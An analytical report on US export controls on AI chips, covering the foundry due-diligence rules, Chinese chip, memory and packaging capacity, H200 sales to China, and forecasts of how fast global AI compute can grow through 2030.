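In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a compute die made by TSMC. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

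The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million such dies. SemiAnalysis put the number at about 2.9 million. Each 910C, Huawei's next accelerator, contains two of these dies, so the stock was enough for about 1 million to 1.45 million accelerators before packaging losses.

Under the existing safeguards, foundries were supposed to investigate any order for a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order dies just under the threshold and have another company combine them in one package. Foundries also have trouble judging a chip's performance from its design file, and their contracts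 may forbid them to examine the file.

### The January 2025 rule, step by step

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due-diligence rule, now uses the process node and the number of transistors in the finished package instead of relying on what the customer says about performance. The foundry knows the node, and it can work out the transistor count with the packaging company.

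The rule covers logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, and any with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export one, the rule presumes that it is a restricted data center chip. The exporter then has to follow the licensing rules for such chips unless one of these conditions applies:

1. The US government has approved the designer, or the designer counts as "authorized". The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom. Authorized designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain other friendly countries, have no Chinese parent, and let the foundry report on their orders.
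2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved packaging company does the packaging and makes the same attestation. The first list had 24 companies, including Amkor, ASE, Powertech, Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises from 30 billion transistors to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. To estimate the count, the exporter multiplies each die's area by the number of transistors that its process can fit in a square millimeter, then adds the results. On a process that fits 100 million per square millimeter, a package reaches the 30 billion limit with 300 mm² of dies. Two 200 mm² dies would therefore exceed it if packaged together, though each has only 20 billion transistors. Nvidia's Rubin is far over the limit with 336 billion, but Nvidia doesn't have to rely on the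 count because it is an approved designer.

Phone chips are usually allowed under the export controls. The XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC made for China's Xiaomi in 2025 on a 3 nm process, has 19 billion transistors and no HBM. But Chinese packaging companies can't be on the approved list, so Chinese designers that had their TSMC dies packaged in China had to move that work to an approved company or to TSMC.

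The reporting requirement is an example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. Every quarter, the foundry tells BIS which restricted chips it sold to each authorized designer, and how many. It also checks for signs of a front company, such as a buyer that pays too much or gives a freight forwarder as the final destination. BIS put this duty on foundries because few foundries can make the chips, while there are far more designers and packaging companies. Under the original text, after April 13, 2026, a designer had to apply for full approval and kept its authorized status for only 180 days after applying.

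On the day it announced the rule, BIS also restricted exports to more companies in China and Singapore (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2025), including Sophgo.

### What changed in November 2026

A Chinese company could still get around the controls by setting up a subsidiary in Southeast Asia, dividing a design into chips below the transistor limit and ordering them from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democratic senator urged the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries (The Star's *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* (2026)).

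A new rule that took effect on November 19 changes the foundry test, although BIS (2026) presented it as being about remote access to chips. The South Korean newspaper ETNews reports that the second and third conditions no longer apply if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. For those designers, only government approval or authorization remains, and companies with a Chinese parent can't get either.

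If foundries apply this literally, it affects much more than AI. A Chinese phone processor with 19 billion transistors would count as a data center chip, and TSMC would need a license to supply it. That could free some N3 wafers for other customers, though Chinese phone chips use only a small part of TSMC's output. An honest startup in Singapore would also need US approval for a small networking chip. ETNews expects Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies to suffer, since six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean and small designers were the main users of the closed routes.

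The same rule requires licenses for shipping advanced AI chips to the five added countries, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. It also requires licenses for supplying data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold for these data centers is a total processing performance of 12 million. BIS calculates this figure by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200, a Hopper-generation GPU, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Existing data centers above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

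The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. But it keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so the legal basis for regulating TSMC is unchanged. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may still revise the details.

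### What SMIC can make without EUV

SMIC, China's largest foundry, can't buy EUV machines because the Netherlands has never licensed ASML to export them to China. SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips with DUV machines by exposing the finest layers several times. In late 2025, TechInsights found a chip made with a newer SMIC process, N+3, in a Huawei phone. TechInsights considered N+3 an advance on SMIC's 7 nm process but much less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process.

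The repeated exposures lower the yield. Suppose ten layers each need four DUV exposures where EUV would need one. That adds 30 exposures. If each one leaves 99 percent of the dies usable, 74 percent survive all 30. The extra exposures also take machine time, so the same machines process fewer wafers.

The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips was close to 40 percent, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. If a wafer has room for 80 dies, a 40 percent yield gives 32 good ones, enough for 16 of Huawei's 910C accelerators. The low yield would make each accelerator expensive, but China can accept that if it has enough wafers.

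SMIC probably has enough 7 nm capacity for Huawei's plans. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips. At 32 good dies per wafer, 1.6 million dies would require 50,000 wafers, or about 4,200 a month. Even at a 20 percent yield, they would require only about 8,300 a month. Outside estimates put SMIC's 7 nm capacity in 2025 in the tens of thousands of wafers a month, though phone chips use many of those.

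SMIC's expansion slightly reduces the equipment available to other foundries. ASML can build roughly 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026, including any it sells to Chinese fabs, and each Chinese wafer needs more time on these machines because it requires multiple exposures.

### Memory and packaging in China

Analysts who have compared the inputs mostly think that HBM limits Chinese accelerator production more than logic dies do. SemiAnalysis argued this in September 2025, estimating that Huawei had acquired about 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung and before the United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024. At eight stacks each, that was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, and SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out around the end of 2025.

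After that, Huawei would depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, which was only starting to produce HBM. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators.

American rules have also targeted HBM production. In January 2025, BIS widened its definition of advanced DRAM because the old figures came from a theoretical industry model that didn't match real chips. The new definition includes less dense memory and any DRAM die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, which HBM needs. The change extended the limits on equipment and American expertise to factories that the old definition had missed.

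Huawei has also been developing its own HBM. Its September 2025 roadmap included an Ascend 950 for the end of 2026 with 144 GB of memory and 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's Rubin has more than five times that bandwidth.

Packaging is an easier step for China, since an interposer needs only older lithography. SJ Semiconductor, JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics all offer some form of advanced packaging. They don't publish their capacity for accelerators, but CSIS reported in 2025 that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, compared with more than 98 percent for TSMC's CoWoS.

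Low packaging yields make the memory shortage worse. Two million HBM stacks are enough to assemble 250,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, but if a quarter of the accelerators fail during packaging, only about 190,000 work. Better packaging could therefore increase China's output by up to a third without any more memory.

Forecasts for Huawei's 2026 output range from around 200,000 accelerators, if CXMT's memory is the limit and packaging stays poor, to 800,000, if Huawei makes all 1.6 million dies and puts two in each package. The higher figure comes from Huawei's reported plans and would require about 6.4 million HBM stacks, three times what SemiAnalysis expected from CXMT. Huawei could get closer to it with leftover foreign memory, faster progress on its own HBM, or designs that need fewer stacks. All these forecasts date from 2025. US officials have given even lower estimates. Jeffrey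 Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

### How H200 sales use shared capacity

When American licenses allow exports to China, Chinese buyers compete for the same factories as everyone else. The H200 has been the main case. TSMC makes its single large compute die on a 5 nm-class process, and the package holds six HBM stacks. Amkor reportedly packages some H200s.

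The United States began reviewing H200 export applications case by case in January 2026. It approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

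Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first chips reached China in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

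AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. The table gives an estimate of what it took to make them, based on the same die yield as in the earlier Rubin estimate and 29 packages per packaging wafer, a common figure for Hopper GPUs.

| Input | Used by 600,000 H200s | Share of estimated supply |
|---|---|---|
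| Logic | 13,200 wafers (5 nm class) | 0.4% of world output at 3 to 5 nm in 2025 |
| Packaging | 21,100 wafers | 1.8% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2026 |
| Memory | 3.6 million stacks of 24 GB | 2% of world HBM demand in 2026 |

These shares are small, but the amounts would matter to a smaller customer. The packaging wafers could have held about 200,000 Rubin GPUs, and the logic wafers could have supplied dies for 300,000 Blackwells. If all ten buyers had each received 100,000 chips, packaging them would have taken about 35,000 wafers, or 3 percent of CoWoS capacity.

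In practice, other customers lose less than this. The H200 uses 5 nm wafers, which are less scarce than N3 wafers, although TSMC can convert 5 nm equipment to N3. It also uses an older type of packaging, CoWoS-S, so its packaging lines can't immediately switch to Blackwell or Rubin. Any H200 that Amkor packages uses contractor capacity that might otherwise go to server processors or networking chips, rather than capacity on TSMC's CoWoS lines. The memory is the easiest part to redirect, because other accelerators still use the same generation of HBM.

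Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive in November, said on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping H200-class products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The new rule, which came out two days earlier, also makes it harder for Chinese companies to use H200s outside the mainland, because a data center serving them needs a license for more than roughly 760 chips.

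Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is about 96,000 GPUs, while 600,000 would be worth $15 billion. Deliveries before the summer were negligible, so they don't explain the gap. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the estimate of 600,000 may be too high.

If the estimate is right, these unused chips reduce the world's computing supply during a shortage. They are in storage for political reasons, whereas finished accelerators in storage would normally suggest that data centers lack electric power. Nvidia or the buyers might be able to sell the chips elsewhere, but no one can recover the wafers and memory used to make them.

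Changing export rules also make capacity harder to plan. Nvidia orders wafers months before it ships a chip, and the government can withdraw permission to export that chip in a day. In April 2025, when the United States began requiring licenses for the H20, a weaker Hopper GPU made for China, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

### Do controls preserve a lead or speed up China's self-sufficiency?

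Supporters of controls can point to how little AI hardware China makes for itself. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's accelerators would provide about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and about 2 percent in 2027. The Council was arguing for keeping the controls, but China's weak HBM supply also suggests that output will be low. Huawei went to great trouble to get TSMC dies and Samsung memory, which it is unlikely to have done if Chinese factories could have supplied equally good ones.

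Chinese developers have complained about the controls too. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Licensed sales could reduce the gap quickly. An H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with about 780 trillion for a 910C. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could therefore do about a quarter more arithmetic than all the 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026, even though the H200 is two generations behind Rubin.

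Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, argued for years that export controls hand the Chinese market to Chinese companies. In an April 2026 interview, he said that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Without competition from Nvidia, Huawei has guaranteed customers, and their orders pay for better chips and give SMIC and CXMT the production experience that raises yields. The best evidence for this view is Chinese companies' progress since 2022. SMIC has moved beyond 7 nm without EUV, CXMT has entered the HBM business, and by August 2026 domestic chips dominated the Chinese market, according to James.

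It is hard to tell how much of this progress the controls caused, and Huang had a large commercial interest in the answer. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first controls on AI chips, and would have supported SMIC and CXMT anyway.

China's restrictions on H200 imports are a problem for his argument. China imposed them after the United States allowed the sales, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. If China protects its chipmakers when American chips are available, selling it more of those chips won't keep it dependent on them. The restrictions also weaken the claim that licensed sales would have given China much more computing power in 2026, because most of the chips never arrived.

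A ban on finished chips cuts China's computing power immediately but gives Huawei more customers, while limits on chipmaking equipment make it harder for SMIC and CXMT to meet that demand. Thompson's proposal to sell China chips but not the machines to make them relies on this difference. The foundry rule works more like a chip ban, since it stops Chinese designers from using TSMC and sends their orders to SMIC.

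There is stronger evidence that controls reduce China's computing power today than that they have sped up its chip industry. That could change if CXMT learns to mass-produce HBM, because memory is the input China lacks most and SMIC already seems to have wafers for more accelerators.

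## How fast can AI compute grow under these limits?

Manufacturers count chips, but AI developers care about how much arithmetic the chips can do. To compare different chip models, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU that can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A chip that is twice as fast counts as two H100e.

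### From wafers to computing power

Growth in the computing power of new chips is the product of three changes:

growth in wafers × change in chips per wafer × change in performance per chip

The wafers can be packaging wafers or logic wafers, depending on which limit output. For packaging, analysts' capacity estimates imply that TSMC processed about 645,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025 and will process 1.2 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, if capacity grows steadily within each year. The 2026 figure is 1.86 times the previous year's total, and the 2027 figure is 1.65 times. The 2027 figure is less reliable because it depends on a market rumor.

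The table assumes that performance per unit of chip area grows by a factor of 1.35 each year. This estimate comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 supplement to a scenario about rapid AI progress. In the two cases where packages grow, every customer moves from 3.3-reticle interposers in 2025 to 5.5 reticles in 2026 and 9 in 2027, so the number of packages per wafer falls from 17 to 10 and then to 5.

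| Case | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages stay the same size | 1.86 × 1 × 1.35 = 2.5 | 1.65 × 1 × 1.35 = 2.2 |
| Packages grow, and so does the compute silicon in them | 1.86 × 0.59 × 2.25 = 2.5 | 1.65 × 0.5 × 2.21 = 1.8 |
| Packages grow, but the compute silicon doesn't | 1.86 × 0.59 × 1.35 = 1.5 | 1.65 × 0.5 × 1.35 = 1.1 |

Larger packages slow the growth of AI compute mainly when the extra area holds something other than compute silicon, such as memory, or stays empty. The 2027 figures for growing packages are an extreme case, because TSMC is still developing its nine-reticle version and customers will use a mix of sizes.

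The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for 2026 as well. Rubin has two compute dies, like Blackwell, so it gains none from a larger interposer, but it has 62 percent more transistors. Performance can also jump when customers move to a new generation of chips. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Performance per chip therefore rose by about 21 percent.

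Logic wafers give a similar result for 2027. If AI's share of N3 rises as Chiam and colleagues expect and total N3 output grows by 12 percent, AI companies will get 1.6 times as many N3 wafers. With chips improving by 1.35 times, the total computing power on those wafers would be 2.2 times as high, or 1.9 times if N3 output didn't grow. Package size doesn't affect this calculation. However, some of the new N3 wafers will only replace the older 5 nm-class wafers that Blackwell uses, so AI's total supply of logic will grow more slowly than its N3 supply.

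Both calculations assume that memory and substrates keep up. If they do, the computing power of new chips should grow about 2.5-fold in 2026 and about twofold in 2027.

Chip sales support the packaging estimate for 2026, though the two may not be independent. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when the H100 arrived, it had grown roughly sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown weren't statistically significant and could also reflect a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July.

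### Yearly sales and the installed stock

The 2.5-fold growth is in sales. The stock of usable chips in data centers grows at a different rate because chips from earlier years keep working.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e, three times the total a year earlier. This implies that about 13 million H100e were sold in 2025. The next table applies the growth rates above to that 13 million and ignores retired chips.

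| Case | Sold in 2026 | Stock at end of 2026 | Sold in 2027 | Stock at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages stay the same size | 33 million | 53 million | 75 million | 128 million |
| Packages and compute silicon grow | 33 million | 53 million | 60 million | 113 million |
| Only packages grow | 20 million | 40 million | 22 million | 62 million |

In the first case the stock grows 2.7 times in 2026 and 2.4 times in 2027. Even in the worst case it triples in two years, although yearly sales hardly rise in 2027.

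AI 2027 similarly forecast that the stock would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100e in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Chip production would grow by a factor of 1.65 a year, with better chips accounting for the rest of the growth. At that rate the stock would have reached about 22 million after one year, close to Epoch's 20 million.

Sales are growing so fast that a delay of a few months between sale and operation leaves a large share of the chips sold not yet running. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025, and if it is two quarters, about 12 million were. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing hardware took about three months, and later that year that it took only weeks. But the full delay may be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale when it ships to a server maker, well before a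 data center receives the chip.

### How one developer can outgrow the industry

The compute used in a training run depends on the world's stock of AI chips, the developer's share of that stock, the portion of that share used for the run, and how long the run lasts. Suppose the stock grows to 2.5 times its size in a year and a developer's share rises from 10 to 15 percent. If nothing else changes, the developer's largest run can use 3.75 times as much compute.

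OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Even so, OpenAI had only 10 to 15 percent of the AI compute in operation worldwide, and the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half between them. Google and Meta use much of their compute to serve cloud customers and to recommend content and advertisements.

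A developer can also gain compute by renting existing chips, which adds nothing to the world's supply. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100e that its rival xAI had built for itself.

The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. Developers can train a model across several sites at once, but a larger site makes large training runs easier.

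A company's compute can't outgrow the world's for long, because its share of the total can't keep rising. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch's example, they start at 20 percent, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, their share rises to 32 percent after one year, 51 percent after two and about 80 percent after three.

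In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Chips also become more cost-effective, so compute probably grows faster than spending.

### How a 2024 forecast has held up

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, Epoch AI made an early attempt to estimate how far chip production would let training runs grow. It expected production of data center GPUs to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, in line with growth in packaging and HBM production. The table compares its main assumptions with later estimates.

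| | Assumption in 2024 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity at end of 2026 | About 87,000 wafers a month, from TSMC's planned growth of 60 percent a year | 130,000 |
| Growth in packaging | 30–100 percent a year | 86 percent in 2026 |
| World output of leading-edge wafers | 100,000–330,000 a month | 270,000–290,000 in 2025 |
| AI's share of leading-edge wafers | About 20 percent of all those made by 2030 | 12 percent at 3 to 5 nm in 2025, just under 60 percent at N3 in 2026 |

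Packaging capacity has grown faster than TSMC planned at the time, at a rate near the top of Epoch's range. The estimated range for total wafer output was wide enough to include the actual output.

The forecast was weakest on competition for the newest node. Epoch considered that GPUs might dominate TSMC's most advanced lines, since Apple had taken around 90 percent of 3 nm production in 2023, but left this out of the main projection. Two years later, AI had taken most of N3. The 650,000 N3 wafers that AI uses in 2026 equal about 19 percent of the world's 2025 output at 3 to 5 nm, not counting wafers for Blackwell. That figure includes wafers for central processors and networking chips, which Epoch's 20 percent didn't cover. Even so, AI has probably reached early about the share that Epoch expected for the decade as a whole.

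In Epoch's median projection, one developer could use 100 million H100e for a single training run by 2030, with a plausible range of 20 million to 400 million. That run would perform about 9 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. Epoch assumed that one developer would hold 10 to 40 percent of the world's data center GPUs and use about 80 percent of its own for training. If the developer holds 25 percent, a run on 100 million H100e requires a world stock of 500 million.

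The stock would have to grow about 1.9-fold each year to go from 20 million at the end of 2025 to 500 million by the end of 2030. It tripled in 2025 and should grow well over twofold in 2026. So far, production is ahead of the median projection, which leaves room for a slowdown later in the decade.

### Can growth continue until 2030?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that limits on chip production are significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from scaling at current rates before 2030, "if investment is sustained". By its figures, chip production could support a training run 100,000 times as large as that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while the current trend requires one only 10,000 times as large.

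The chip estimates rest largely on the same 2024 study, so this does not independently confirm Epoch's forecast. The margin is also smaller than a factor of ten. Epoch's median estimate is for a training run about 45,000 times the size of GPT-4's, and the bottom of its range, 5,000 times, would fall short of the trend. The review came out in February 2026, a month before Chiam and colleagues described the N3 shortage, but it did note that large AI companies could keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of the available chips.

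Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* similarly concludes that growth in compute, investment, hardware and energy is feasible through 2030. It lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or power among the most credible reasons growth might slow.

By May 2026, Epoch AI was more worried about cost. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world economy. Once the leading developers can't increase their share of the industry's compute, their own compute can grow fourfold a year only if the total does too. Chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so buying four times as much compute takes roughly three times the money. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would rise to about $3 trillion in 2028 and over $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch considers spending on this scale feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic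 growth.

Long construction times also make it harder to scale up gradually. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies prefer to see whether each increase in compute was worth the money before paying for the next. That was easy when developers could rent the chips they needed, but larger increases now require new data centers and fabs. A fab takes two to three years to open, by which time a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year will want 16 to 64 times as much. It would have to commit to that increase before seeing what the intermediate steps achieved.

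The stock of compute would keep growing even if annual sales leveled off. If companies sold 75 million H100e in 2027 and in every year afterward, the stock would grow by 59 percent in 2028 and 37 percent in 2029.

### What happens after AI has taken most of N3?

Analysts disagree about how much of the recent growth can be repeated. Some of it came from displacing phone and PC chips on N3. If AI's share of N3 reaches 86 percent in 2027, there will be little room left for that, and further growth will have to come from new fabs and better chips.

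The 2024 study projected that leading-edge wafer output would grow by 5 to 20 percent a year. With chips improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, new computing power would then grow by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.6 a year, far below the recent 2.5.

But that range assumed slower growth in TSMC's capital spending. Epoch AI also estimated that if TSMC increased this spending by 50 percent a year, wafer capacity could grow by about 27 percent a year. TSMC's 2026 budget is 46 to 56 percent above its 2025 spending, which roughly matches that rate for at least one year. If wafer capacity grows by 27 percent a year and performance improves 1.35 times a year, AI compute would grow about 1.7 times a year.

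Capacity on the newest node, N2, is growing much faster than the average. C.C. Wei said that a figure of 70 percent a year for N2 was too low, but even that rate would let computing power grow 2.3 times a year if AI kept a constant share of the node. AI has already displaced phone chips on N3 and has room to displace more there. It could also displace them on N2, though not quickly, because phone makers moved to N2 early and have reserved much of it.

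There may be more room on N3 too. If cloud AI uses 35 percent of N3 wafers in 2026, UBS's lower estimate, AI companies could nearly triple their N3 wafers before displacing all other customers.

These estimates suggest that growth in new computing power will slow from about 2.5 times a year to between 1.7 and 2.3 times by 2028. Reaching the top of that range requires TSMC to fill its N2 fabs on schedule and give AI at least a constant share of their output. Limited memory supply could lower the whole range.

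Better software and memory let developers do more with each unit of computing power. *Agentic inference* means running AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Part of the difference presumably comes from faster memory, because these models must reread a long record of their work to generate each new word. Measuring capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e) therefore understates how quickly some useful capacity is growing.

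Demand may be growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that inference capacity for a given model grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, grows roughly tenfold. The demand figure is uncertain because it relies on reports from Google and other providers whose models differ greatly in size. Efficiency gains also add to demand by making new uses affordable. Epoch expects a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models and push ordinary users toward smaller ones, which are also improving quickly.

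So better software can keep AI improving when chip production slows, but it won't necessarily leave chips unsold.

### Could the shortage turn into a surplus?

In September 2026, the technology analysts Ben Bajarin and Jay Goldberg debated the pace of AI compute growth on their podcast, *The Circuit*. According to Wallstreetcn's account, they agreed that most of the extra output of chips, memory and substrates will arrive in 2028. Manufacturers waited for long-term orders before expanding. Those orders came in late 2025 and early 2026, and new plants take 24 to 36 months.

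Bajarin expects supply to be tightest in 2027 and demand to exceed it by 5 to 10 percent in 2028. He thinks the shortage of chips and data centers has kept AI companies from building too much, unlike in earlier construction booms such as railways.

Goldberg expects a glut in 2028. He says every boom in the chip industry's 50-year history has ended in overcapacity, and that during each one people said this time was different. He points to TSMC's nearly 20 construction projects, seven new Micron plants and large investments by Samsung and SK Hynix. Customers who fear a shortage also place the same order with several suppliers, then cancel the extras when delivery times shorten. Manufacturers with high fixed costs would then cut prices to keep their factories full.

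TSMC's checks on its customers protect it against some duplicate orders, but they offer less protection if customers can't pay for as many chips in 2028 as they wanted in 2026.

A rough calculation shows that supply could exceed demand in 2027 even if customers' budgets don't fall. Suppose demand in 2026 is 30 to 50 percent above supply, as an analyst suggested to TSMC in July for its most advanced wafers. If factories can supply 100 units of computing power that year, customers want 130 to 150. If budgets then stay flat and chips provide 30 percent more computing power per dollar, customers can buy 169 to 195 units in 2027. But if supply grows to 2.2 times its 2026 level, factories can deliver 220 units, and budgets would have to rise by 13 to 30 percent for customers to buy them all.

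The largest cloud companies have recently increased capital spending by about 70 percent a year, but it is unclear how long they can continue. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings. Epoch AI estimates that these five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, so a change of plan at two or three of them would affect the whole industry.

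Doubts about this spending grew in the autumn. Chen (2026), in *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging*, reported on November 9 that worries about an overheated market had returned, partly because data centers were late, power and permits were a problem, and hundreds of billions of dollars in capital spending might be deferred. According to 张's transcript of TSMC's October call, an analyst asked how the company would avoid overbuilding if power, financing or parts ran short.

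Chips can go unsold because data centers open late or because demand is weak, and suppliers might find it hard to tell which. If a building opens six months late, its chips may sit in storage, but the owner still wants them. If lenders stop financing new buildings, the orders disappear.

Orders had not weakened noticeably by late autumn. In October, TSMC forecast that its revenue would rise 14 percent from the third quarter to the fourth, at the midpoint of its range. It said it was planning cautiously for 2027 because expensive components and an uncertain economy were hurting consumer products, but it described AI demand as very strong.

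A surplus before 2028 would therefore require a sharp change in funding. It becomes much more plausible in 2028, because the new N3 fabs, packaging lines and memory plants will be adding output at about the same time.

A surplus would at first give AI developers with money more compute, since chips already in production would become cheaper and nobody would have to compete for them. But TSMC can respond to a surplus by postponing orders of machines for fabs it hasn't equipped. If it did so in 2028, the resulting shortage of wafers would limit chip production from about 2030.
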